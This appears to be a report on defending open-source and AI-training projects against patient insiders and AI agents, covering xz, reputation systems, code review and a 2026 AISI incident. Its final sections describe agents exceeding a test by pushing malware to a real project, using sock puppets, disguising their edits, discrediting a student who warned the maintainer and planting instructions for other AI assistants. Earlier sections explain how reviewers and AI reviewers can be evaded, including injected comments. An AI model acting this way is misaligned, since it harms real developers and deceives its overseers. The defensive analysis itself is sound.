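Debian, the kernel and Apache infer intent mainly from past conduct, but a patient insider will behave well for as long as it takes to gain trust. Vouch requires only an introduction. An identity check does not reveal a person's plans either, but it makes carrying out harmful ones riskier, because someone whom two members have met, and whose real name they know, can lose a career or face prosecution.

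### Scoring the xz attacker

Debian's procedure takes a lot of members' time, so researchers have tried to calculate trustworthiness from public records instead. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that flags suspicious commits without reading the code. Part of the tool checks each contributor against seven yes-or-no rules covering six factors, and labels those who break at least half of the rules untrusted and the rest trusted.

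The table applies these rules to Tan at two points in time, using the settings that Gonzalez and colleagues used for a sample of 100 JavaScript projects. The dates come from Nealon, who found that Tan wrote their first commit to xz in late January 2022, a year after opening their GitHub account.

| Factor | What counts against a contributor | First commit, January 2022 | First release, March 2023 |
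|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable username | No GitHub account matches | Passes | Passes |
| Account age | Account is only days old | Passes: 12 months | Passes: 26 months |
| Number of commits | Few other commits | Fails: none | Passes, or narrowly fails |
| Number of commits | This is the first commit | Fails | Passes |
| Time since first commit | No more than 7 days | Fails | Passes: about 14 months |
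| Spread of commits over time | At least half fall on one day | Fails: one out of one | Passes |
| Rejected pull requests | At least half rejected | Passes | Passes |
| **Result** | **Untrusted at 50% or more** | **4 of 7 (57%): untrusted** | **0 or 1 of 7 (at most 14%): trusted** |

The only doubtful entry is the number of commits in 2023. The cut-off is 0.05, which seems to mean 5% of the project's commits. Tan might have fallen short of that in a project as old as xz, but the result would have been the same.

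Tan's label would soon have switched from untrusted to trusted in 2022, because a second commit more than a week after the first would have left only two broken rules, or 29%. The rule about rejected pull requests was also of little use by 2023, because from December 2022 Tan could merge Tan's own requests without asking anyone.

Gonzalez and colleagues intended the label to be used alongside other checks. It is an input to one of seven further rules about the commit itself, such as whether it alters sensitive files or is unusually large for its author. Their best example is event-stream, a JavaScript package with 1.9 million weekly downloads. Its owner had given extra access to a contributor, who then planted a backdoor in 2018. The tool labelled that contributor trusted but still flagged the malicious commit. The commit broke exactly a third of the rules, so the tool caught it only because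 the researchers had lowered the threshold from a half to a third for this test.

The tool found the malicious commit in eight of the 15 projects known to have one. Its trust label contributed little, since it rated the author trusted in 13 of the 15 cases. Thirteen of the projects were infected with the same malware, which spreads by altering build files, so many of these authors were probably victims and the label was correct for them. In all but one of the 100 healthy projects, the tool flagged under 5% of commits, which a maintainer could tolerate. It would have struggled with xz, though, because the tool reads only commits and Tan put the crucial script only in the release archive. Compressed test files are also not on the default list of sensitive file types.

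Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose to score people on their security record instead of their general activity. Nobody has built the system yet. Two of its seven signals concern a person's own work: the vulnerabilities they introduce and how fast they fix them, and their use of dependencies with known flaws. The other five concern how they run their projects, namely whether they use code scanning, signing, protected branches (which block unapproved changes), a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and automated checks. In one version that they suggest, the score for a person is

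R = (α_1 × S_1 + α_2 × S_2 + … + α_7 × S_7) × C

Each S is a signal scored from 0 to 1, and each α is that signal's weight, which the researchers still have to determine. C adjusts for how long the person has been active and how well connected they are to other developers. The signals also give more weight to work on widely used packages.

Kalu and colleagues find that in the xz case, Tan would have scored low on joining in October 2021, with a nine-month-old account and little public history. Most honest newcomers would have scored low too, and Kalu and colleagues propose only to check such people's work more carefully, not to reject them. By March 2023, though, Tan had been active for much longer and was working closely with the maintainer of a very widely used package. The five signals about running a project are also mostly settings that someone taking over a project can switch on in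 an afternoon. Kalu and colleagues concede that reputation systems are ineffective against insiders who build trust deliberately, but point out that such attacks take considerable resources. They also say that they assume good intentions and use their signals to measure expertise.

GitHub already applies a very simple reputation rule. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests a user can have open at once. Chiang (2026), in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, notes that since October they can automatically exempt users with old enough accounts or enough merged requests. This is a sensible way to limit volume, but a poor test of trust, because it would have exempted Tan.

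### Reputation in practice, and how to fake it

Developers already rely on reputation informally. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 developers who use the programming language Rust about the outside packages they use. Only 24% said they always or often review the code before adding or updating a package, but 51% said the reputation of the people behind a package always or often affects how carefully they review it. A contributor who builds a good reputation therefore gets less scrutiny, which helps a malicious insider who is willing to wait before doing harm.

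The same survey suggests that developers often do not recognize people who have worked on the same code. Hamer and colleagues showed each respondent the names of ten developers, about half of whom had worked on the same code as the respondent, according to project records. In 41% of those cases, the respondent had never heard of the person. The figure was still 12% where one of the two had reviewed the other's work. The researchers also asked how closely respondents would check code from each of the ten. Of the 241 people who answered fully, 148 gave the same answer for all ten, although some had misread the question. How central a developer was in the network of collaborators explained at most 13% of the variation in the answers. Hamer and colleagues nevertheless recommend an official badge for reputable contributors. The badge would save people time, but it would also give attackers a clear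 goal.

Some of the records behind such scores are easy to forge. In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) examined the figures people use to judge projects. A fake GitHub star, the site's equivalent of a "like", costs as little as €0.08, although GitHub usually detects and removes the cheapest ones within a month. More durable stars cost about €0.80. Scripts can inflate download counts, and a project's owner can invent its entire commit history. Swierzy and colleagues also found 71,710 fake packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, or 2% of all packages there. Their creators wanted to make other packages look important and collect rewards. Of the thousand packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fakes.

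People can steal credit for real work as well. Git, the program that most projects use to record changes, accepts any name and email address as the author of a commit, and GitHub links the commit to whichever account has registered that address. An attacker can put a respected developer's name on commits in a new project, or claim an address that appears in old commits but belongs to no account and take credit for them. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports 573,043 addresses that an attacker could claim this way, and weaknesses of this general kind in 85.9% of the 50,328 important projects studied. Signed commits would help, but 95.4% of the users in the data had never signed one.

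These weaknesses become worse when software combines several scores. A programmer posting as rosslazer in *Show HN* collected Vouch lists from across GitHub and turned them into a reputation index that gives more weight to endorsements from projects with many stars. The next step was to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically. An attacker could then create a project, buy it a thousand stars and vouch for as many sock puppets as needed.

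Swierzy and colleagues recommend that a person review the evidence, paying most attention to how a contributor's record developed over the years and to links with people already known to be genuine. This would catch most bought reputations, but it would not have caught Tan, whose record was real.

### What stricter admission costs

Vetting rules burden honest newcomers first, because any first-time contributor breaks every rule that Tan broke in January 2022. Kalu and colleagues expect scoring to put some people off contributing, and suggest limiting it to critical projects such as the Linux kernel. Some projects have gone further. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that Flue and tldraw, two projects whose developers rely heavily on AI, refuse outside pull requests and have their own AI agents make the changes. That stops low-quality contributions, but it also removes the usual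 way for a stranger to become a maintainer, and the projects will need new maintainers when the current ones retire.

Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era*, argues that these limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, since the malicious xz releases came from an account that the project already trusted. This is right about insiders who patiently earn trust, but complete openness is also dangerous. Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages and let anyone join, shut down, and its closing announcement linked open membership to whether it could still operate safely.

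Identity checks can expose contributors who use pseudonyms. The kernel used to require real names on sign-off lines, but since 2023 it has asked only for a "known identity", which can be a long-standing pseudonym. Apache keeps the contributor's legal name and shows the public only the pseudonym, which protects people better than full publicity but requires those who hold the names to keep them safe. Public blacklists do more harm if they are wrong. A Vouch file can show anyone a person's username and the reason for denouncing them, and other projects may copy the entry without hearing the other side. Kalu and colleagues would keep scores private and let contributors choose whether to share them, which is fairer but leaves a maintainer with no information about anyone who declines.

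Projects may also exclude people by country. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the stable releases of the Linux kernel, removed about a dozen people from the kernel's list of maintainers, nearly all of whom had Russian email addresses. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided enough documentation. Torvalds defended the decision. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later explained that it concerned people whose employers were under US sanctions. By that account they were removed because of their employers, not their nationality, but there was no public discussion beforehand, and many developers took the removals as a judgement on Russians.

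A project based in the United States may have to obey sanctions. But the removal does little to prevent infiltration, because it affected people who had openly used Russian addresses for years, and a spy would have picked a different one. The attacker behind "Jia Tan" was free to choose that name, and nobody knows their nationality. The kernel also lost people who knew particular drivers well.

### Rules for an open AI project

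An AI project cannot test outside contributors' intent when it admits them, but it can limit the damage from a wrong decision and make a false identity hard to maintain. Four rules would help, and a small project could follow all of them.

Each grant of access should cover one area. Debian Maintainers, a junior grade, may upload only the packages that a full member has assigned to them, and kernel maintainers look after a particular part of the code. An AI project could grant access separately for documentation, training code, data filters, the tests that score a model, and the publication of weights. In 2023 Tan took on maintenance tasks such as translations, but doing those well is little evidence that someone should control releases. Przymus and Durieux observe that the attack depended more on Tan's position as a maintainer who built releases by hand than on write access to the repository.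 The project should therefore grant the right to publish last, and only after a meeting in person or confirmation from an employer. Most contributors would never need that check, so people who must stay pseudonymous could still do useful work elsewhere in the project. However, a small team will sometimes have to wait for the one person who can approve a filter change.

Waiting periods deter attackers in a hurry, such as the strangers who asked OpenJS for maintainer status after contributing almost nothing. A waiting period would have done little against Tan, who waited about 14 months between the first patch and commit rights, more than twice Debian's minimum. Waiting works better if the period starts again with each new right. Six months for code, another six for data filters and another six for releases would add up to a year and a half of useful work, and each promotion would give other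 people a chance to ask questions. The delay is hard on projects that badly need help, but they can merge a newcomer's good patches in the meantime without promoting anyone.

Projects should not give anyone more access while others are pressing for it. Like xz, F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, has faced similar pressure. Willison (2024) relates how F-Droid's Hans-Christoph Steiner saw a new contributor offer a popular improvement to its search while unfamiliar accounts pushed for a quick merge. The change would have let attackers tamper with a database. A maintainer can check whether the people complaining have ever done any work on the project. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) identifies a similar warning sign in the xz emails, whose senders favoured Tan and had little involvement with the code. A written rule could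 pause promotions for three months after any such campaign and require the agreement of someone outside the project. It would also give an exhausted maintainer a reason to say no without accusing anyone. Some of the complaints will be genuine, and those users will have to wait longer for their fixes.

Unused access should expire. Apache holds that merit does not expire, so a committer who has been away for years normally keeps the status. This is fair to volunteers, but an idle account is useful to a thief because its owner may not notice strange activity. Kalu and colleagues mention the 2018 attack on ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, in which intruders used a maintainer's login to publish malicious versions. Holtgrave and colleagues point out that old email addresses add to the risk, because a stranger can buy an expired domain and take over the addresses on it. A project can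 keep the person's name on its list of committers but withdraw the login after, say, six months without use. A returning committer would confirm their identity through a colleague who knows them, not by email alone. Expiry would not have affected Tan, who was active throughout, but it leaves fewer accounts for the maintainers to watch.

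## Reviewing changes from people who are already trusted

Admission checks will sometimes let an attacker in. After that, the main safeguard is the person who reviews each change before it takes effect. Large projects rely on review to catch mistakes, but it is less clear how often review catches flaws added on purpose, because testing this on a real project means deceiving the reviewers. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota ran such a test on the Linux kernel in 2020.

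### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

Wu and Lu used the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that seems to fix a minor problem but introduces a serious one. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* claimed to show that such an attack on the Linux kernel was practical. Critics objected to the deception, and in December 2020 Wu and Lu described their procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They had prepared three faulty patches, each under five lines, and a correct version of each. Whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu pointed out the bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied the proper fix. The university's ethics board decided afterward that this was not research on human subjects.

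The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, investigated in spring 2021 and gave a different account. It found that the team had sent five patches under false names. Greg Kroah-Hartman went through the patches one by one in a talk, *Trust and the Linux development model* (Greg KH, 2024).

| Patch | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meant to be faulty, but its authors had misunderstood the code and it was valid | A maintainer accepted it; developers later removed it because of the false name |
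| 2 | A duplicate attempt to fix a bug that an automated tester had reported | The maintainer rejected it at once |
| 3 | Faulty | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, but the sender ignored them |
| 4 | Faulty | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, and the sender apologised |
| 5 | A genuine fix, sent from the wrong account by mistake | Maintainers ignored it because the author's name was "James Bond" |

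Kroah-Hartman concluded that the maintainers had caught everything and that the kernel's process works, then added, "We got lucky". However, *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* (destinyland) quotes an LWN report saying that maintainers rejected all three faulty patches, but not always because of the planted bug. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, one reviewer, error27 (2021), recalls finding other bugs in a patch and then hearing from the researchers that the planted one had slipped past. The reviewer still maintains that it was not a bug.

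Three patches are too few to establish a detection rate, even if everyone agreed about them. Wu and Lu's paper also reports that kernel maintainers catch only about 19% of one type of memory bug when the patch involves several parts of a program running at once. That figure does not come from a controlled test of reviewers, and the researchers withdrew the paper in April 2021.

### The emergency re-review

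The affair became a crisis because of a patch that had nothing to do with the experiment. On 6 April 2021, another Minnesota developer posted a faulty fix based on the output of a new analysis tool. Within two days, two kernel developers had questioned or rejected it, according to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021). Kroah-Hartman thought the patch was a continuation of the experiment. He told maintainers to reject the university's patches by default, proposed to undo 190 of its past changes, and listed 68 more that needed checking by hand. The advisory board said within days that the recent patches seemed honest. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, later asked on the mailing list whether the kernel side owed the university an apology too, for still repeating the accusation at the end of April.

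Developers then re-reviewed 435 of the university's past commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

- 349 were correct.
- 39 were wrong and still needed fixing.
- 25 were wrong, but later commits had already fixed them.
- 12 no longer mattered.
- 9 dated from before the research group existed.
- 1 came out at its author's request.

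Kroah-Hartman says in his slides that about 20% of the commits were incorrect, which seems to count every commit except the 349. The 39 and the 25 add up to 64, or about 15% of the commits.

Those 64 commits are better evidence about review than the experiment was. The university says it sent all its pre-August 2020 patches in good faith, and the board found no planted flaws among the accepted ones. So people who were hiding nothing got dozens of faulty changes past the kernel's reviewers, mostly in rarely run error-handling code in obscure drivers. Someone who deliberately chose where to put a flaw could expect to do at least as well.

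More than 80 developers took part in the re-review and reverted 37 patches, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. A project like xz could not have found that many people. The kernel's rules now allow research on developers' behavior only if those developers have opted in. An AI company can also plant flaws to test its own review process, provided its reviewers have agreed to occasional tests and someone who knows about each flaw can block the merge.

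### How many flaws reviewers find in controlled studies

Controlled studies can measure how often reviewers miss flaws, because the researchers know which flaws are in the code. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review code that failed to check the data it received, a common and well-known security flaw. The researchers warned those who missed it and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still did not find it.

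Reviewers who are checking whether a change works can easily overlook that it is dangerous, so what they look for makes a large difference. In a similar experiment with 150 people, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

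Most of these participants were reading unfamiliar code with little at stake, so a maintainer who knows the project might do better. But nobody had disguised the flaws, and deliberately hidden ones might be harder to find. The results may also transfer poorly to training code, where a harmful change can be a slightly wrong number that doesn't look like a security hole.

### Changes that skip review

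The kernel's rules require developers to post patches on a public mailing list before a maintainer merges them, with an exception for sensitive security fixes. Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues checked how well people follow this rule in *The Sound of Silence* (2020). They subscribed to all of the roughly 200 public lists, collected seven months of messages in 2019, and searched them for patches with text similar to each of 30,396 commits. They found no email for 1,240 commits, about 4%.

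The true number of unposted changes is lower, because the matching sometimes fails and some patches went out before the collection began. The 1,240 also include 64 commits that only undid earlier ones and 48 by Linus Torvalds, who has the final say anyway. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore wrote to 18 developers who had written other unmatched patches. Fourteen answered, and all confirmed that they had never posted the patches publicly. One maintainer had merged 40 of their own patches this way and was surprised by the number. Most of those patches were small style changes, but a few were invasive. Maintainers usually explained that they had forgotten to send the patch to the list.

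Some companies that maintain kernel code for their own hardware deliberately skip public review. One employee writes a patch, another merges it as the official maintainer, and any discussion takes place inside the company. Ramsauer and colleagues do not suggest that any of these people meant harm. But a patient insider who became a maintainer could occasionally skip the mailing list without attracting notice, since honest maintainers do it too.

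### Two-person review as a rule that the server enforces

Nobody can forget a rule that the server enforces. On GitHub, for example, an administrator can protect the main branch, the copy of the code that releases and training runs are built from. The server then refuses every change until an account other than the author's has approved it. Four settings decide whether this really involves two people:

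- An approval lapses when the author edits the change. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then replace it.
- Someone other than the last person to edit the change must approve it. Otherwise a reviewer could add code to a colleague's pull request and approve it alone.
- The rule also binds administrators.
- Switching the rule off takes two people and leaves a record.

Version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software against tampering, defines four levels of requirements for source code. Level 1 requires a project to keep its code in a version control system. Level 2 adds a lasting history of who changed what and when. Level 3 requires the system to continuously enforce the organisation's own rules on important branches. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on those branches, so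 a trusted author needs one trusted reviewer and an outsider needs two.

In early 2024, xz could have met that fourth level with Lasse Collin and Jia Tan as its two trusted people. The standard can establish that a second person clicked "approve", but not that they read the change or were honest.

Many approvers defer to authors they trust, much as the surveyed Rust developers let reputation affect how carefully they reviewed a package. Authors can also learn which colleague approves changes quickly and keep asking that person. A company can make this harder by automatically assigning reviewers at random from the people who know the code.

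Sometimes the attacker also controls the account that approves the change. It may be a sock puppet that earned its own approval rights, or a colleague's account that the attacker has taken over. The organisation should therefore check the identity of everyone who can approve changes, and require a physical security key for each approval.

Emergency overrides exist because a service sometimes breaks when only one engineer is awake. An override should notify the whole team at once, expire after a few hours, and lead to a full review the next day by someone who was not involved. Overrides are less necessary for training than for customer-facing services, because engineers can usually stop a run and restart it from the last checkpoint.

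Reviewers can't read some files, such as the test files that hid most of the xz backdoor. A second reviewer who approves such a file is also guessing at what it contains.

### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review.

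xAI announced three fixes. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch the chatbot's answers around the clock. The second fix addresses the cause most directly. It also suggests that the earlier process had relied on people choosing to follow it. In February 2025 Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, had already blamed another unwelcome prompt change on an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but they have to take the company's word that the published version is the one in use.

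Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok brought up the subject of the new instruction with everyone. A change to a training program may have no visible effect until the model is finished, so a company cannot count on users to find it.

### What a second or third reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses a planted flaw half the time and reviewers' misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss it 25% of the time and three will all miss it 12.5% of the time. Half is a round number, but a reasonable one given that 41% of Braz and Fregnan's participants missed a common flaw even after a warning.

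In practice, misses are correlated, because colleagues have similar training and look at the same part of the code. Suppose instead that a quarter of planted flaws are impossible for any reviewer to see, perhaps because they are in a binary file, and that each reviewer independently misses a third of the rest. One reviewer still misses half of all flaws, since 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The chance that k reviewers all miss a flaw is now

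P = 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3)^k

which can never fall below a quarter. If an attacker makes five separate attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − P)^5.

| Reviewers besides the author | One attempt, independent | One attempt, correlated | Five attempts, independent | Five attempts, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| Two | 25% | 33% | 76% | 87% |
| Three | 12.5% | 28% | 49% | 80% |

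Ordinary two-person review corresponds to the top row, because the attacker is one of the two people.

The last two columns assume that getting caught costs the attacker nothing. This is closer to the truth than it sounds. The kernel maintainers who rejected patches 3 and 4 took them for honest mistakes and offered to help. Let e be the chance that a caught flaw leads to the attacker's removal. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or lose their access then succeeds with probability

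P / (P + (1 − P) × e)

With two correlated reviewers and e at 10%, this is 83%. A third reviewer brings it down only to 79%. Keeping two reviewers but raising e to 50% brings it down to 50%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that a team with two reviewers should put its next hour of effort into following up the serious flaws it catches. It could keep a list of them by author and, after the second or third, ask someone from another team to read everything that person has changed. Most of the people this singles out will be careless or overworked, and the extra reading will help them too.

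### Treating every change as possibly hostile

Guenter Roeck, a kernel maintainer, drew a harsher lesson from the Minnesota affair. He wrote that maintainers would have to stop assuming that a contribution is well-intended and instead "assume the contribution is malicious". He also said he was now much less inclined to accept small fixes from strangers, which hurts the honest ones too.

His view has since become common among companies that depend on open-source software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 companies. Several said that they treat every commit as possibly malicious. Participants also recommended sandboxing and checks by more than one person. They found intent very hard to judge, because a malicious flaw and an honest bug can look the same. One participant argued that a single commit reveals little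 and that reviewers can learn more from a person's full commit history. Another remarked that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots", as the attack on xz had shown.

Twelve people from six US government agencies discussed the same question four months later. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, report that some organisations check the identity of every maintainer whose software they use. Other participants preferred partial trust that varies with the kind of software. Users of open-source software can see the work without knowing who did it, whereas customers of a commercial product know the supplier but cannot see the work. One participant pointed out that an attacker can copy a well-known type of mistake and later pass it off as an accident. Another said that nobody is really reviewing open-source code, although many people could. These are the opinions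 of small invited groups who spoke anonymously, and they do not measure how well the policies work.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli write in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) that the known attempts to backdoor widely used open-source projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review".

A team can scrutinize changes without distrusting the colleagues who wrote them if it asks everyone for the same evidence. The kernel's rules for academic researchers are a good model. Anyone submitting a patch must state the problem, how they found it, how a running system could reach it, why the change is correct and how they tested it. An honest contributor can usually answer in a few minutes, but a dishonest one has to invent answers that a reviewer can check, and leaves a written record for others to consult later.

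### A review procedure for training code

The kernel can tolerate a lot of imperfect review because its developers keep repairing the code. In 2021, 17% of its commits were marked as fixes for earlier ones. Kroah-Hartman describes the trust between kernel developers as confidence that a person "will be there to fix it when you get it wrong". Relying on later fixes works less well for training code. A team can undo a bad commit in seconds, but a model that has trained on the wrong data for three weeks keeps the effects, and the team may have to pay for the run again. Reviewers of training code therefore need to catch more before the run starts.

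Reviewers cannot read everything with equal care, so the strictest rules should cover the files that determine what the model learns and how the company evaluates it. GitHub and similar sites let a project name owners for particular files and block changes that an owner has not approved. For each kind of file, the table lists a suggested second owner, from a different team where possible, and a test that does not depend on the reviewer noticing a problem.

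| Files | What a harmful change could do | Second owner | Test before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loaders, which feed examples to the training program | Drop, repeat or replace examples | Someone from the data team | List the examples in the first thousand batches before and after the change, and compare |
| Reward code, including verifiers | Reward behaviour that the company does not want | Someone who does not train that model | Score the same saved attempts with both versions, and read those whose scores changed |
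| Evaluation code | Hide a fault in the model | Someone who does not report to the head of the training run | Run both versions on the same checkpoint |
| Configuration: the settings and file locations for a run | Point the run at other data or another checkpoint, or slow down learning | The engineer responsible for the run | Print every setting that will differ, including defaults |
| Build scripts, and the list of file owners | Get around all the other rules | Someone from the security team | Build from a clean copy on a separate machine |

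The loader test is particularly useful because many changes to loaders are presented only as speedups. Such a change should leave the order of examples unchanged, and a computer can check this in minutes. Configuration needs more attention than it usually gets, because a one-character change to a file path looks trivial but can replace an entire dataset. These checks would also make sabotage harder for an insider with a grudge, like the ByteDance intern who allegedly tampered with a training run.

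Binary files should stay out of the code repository wherever possible. If a test needs one, the author should submit a readable program that generates it, and the build pipeline should run that program itself. For files that are too large or too expensive to regenerate for each review, such as checkpoints and processed datasets, the team can use separate storage and put only a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) in the repository. This ensures that nobody can replace the file without a reviewed change to the code, although it does not establish that the file is harmless.

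Very large changes wear reviewers out, and an attacker can hide one bad line among thousands of dull ones. A team could set a limit of a few hundred lines and ask authors to split anything longer. For a long mechanical change, such as renaming a function everywhere, the author should submit the script that made the change, and the reviewer should run it and confirm that the result is identical. When someone copies in a whole outside library, the reviewer should compare it with the official version and read only the differences. These rules slow people down, and researchers who run many small experiments will resent them. A company can reasonably exempt experiments whose code and results never reach a model that it will release or use internally, as long as the server enforces that separation.

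### What AI reviewers can and cannot do

AI models can take on part of this reading. A model can review a two-thousand-line change as thoroughly as a short one, at any hour, and the team can ask it narrow questions, such as whether any line alters which examples the loader selects. It can also check whether the author's description matches the code. Participants at the government summit listed spotting possibly malicious commits among their uses for language models, though they described the models' quality as anything from amazing to "dopey". Human reviewers improved a lot when Braz and Aeberhard's team asked them to concentrate on security, so it makes sense to run a separate pass that looks only for sabotage.

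AI reviewers also have weaknesses that human reviewers do not. An author can put an instruction to the model in a code comment, telling it that the security team has already approved the next file. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so running it three times is much closer to the correlated column of the table than to the independent one. An insider who can use the reviewing model privately can also keep revising and testing a harmful change, then submit only a version that passes. No colleague sees the failed attempts, so e is zero for all of them. A team can limit this by logging everyone's use of the reviewing model, keeping its exact instructions secret, and sometimes using a different model.

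Tools that look for unusual behaviour have a similar limit. In a talk on detecting suspicious commits, Shree concludes that such signals can help decide where a human should look but are never enough alone. It is sensible to treat AI reviewers the same way. If the model flags a change, another person should read it more closely, but a clean report should not count as one of the two approvals.

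## Handling contributions made by AI agents

AI models now write many of the changes that reviewers have to read. This weakens several of the protections described so far, because they work mainly by taking up an attacker's time. Jia Tan's routine work on xz took more than two years, but an AI agent can do that sort of work in minutes. A maintainer still needs about as long as before to check a plausible patch.

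One attacker can also run many contributors at once. Suppose a fake contributor has a 2% chance of ever earning commit rights on a small project. A person who works by hand on one project will almost certainly fail. Someone whose agents work under 100 names on 100 projects gets in somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 87%

The 2% figure is illustrative, and the calculation applies to an attacker who does not care which project they compromise. An attacker who wants one particular library gains less, though agents can still pose as a crowd of impatient users, as "Kumar" and "Ens" did with xz.

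AI agents weaken waiting periods more than other checks, because an agent can fill the time with useful patches with little effort from its operator. Meeting a contributor in person or calling a named employer is more reliable, since an agent cannot show up in person.

An agent can also start with a reputation that a person earned. According to Joe Brockmeier of the Linux news site LWN, an agent in the Fedora project worked through an account linked to an existing contributor. It assigned bugs to that account, sent patches to other projects, and closed the bugs after maintainers merged the patches. The description of one pull request, for Fedora's installer, did not match the code.

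### An attack on a real project during a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally caused the best-documented case in July 2026 while comparing two simulated computer networks. An agent had to break in and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 belonged to one long chain of activity, so the number of runs is a better guide to frequency. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

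In the worst run, Mythos 5 had failed to get in by the permitted routes. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, then searched for a project whose software that machine might download. It picked one whose developers were not involved in the test and sent them a pull request containing malicious code. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that after the maintainer rejected the request, the agent submitted a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it. It also sent messages to real people and left instructions for their AI coding assistants to find. The Hacker News reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

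GitHub does not run a newcomer's code in a project's automatic checks until a maintainer agrees. Red Sky Alliance, a security group, credits this delay with giving the reviewer a chance to catch an AI agent's malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that an outsider also helped. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the agent's pull request contained malware. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a sock puppet to discredit Demir. The maintainer still refused the pull request, and the run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

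This refusal, like those at OpenJS, is weak evidence of how a project would handle a patient attacker, because the agent was a stranger asking for a merge within two days. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's own monitoring was also late. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual data transfers until the morning of the 28th. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

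The test conditions limit how far these results generalise. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the safety classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. No one had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the faulty tasks explain only part of the misbehaviour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no sign of similar activity outside testing.

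### What the follow-up studies found

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a summary of experiments on why the model had done this. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so an obvious explanation was that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools.

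On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Yet when asked directly, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even with only about four of the additions.

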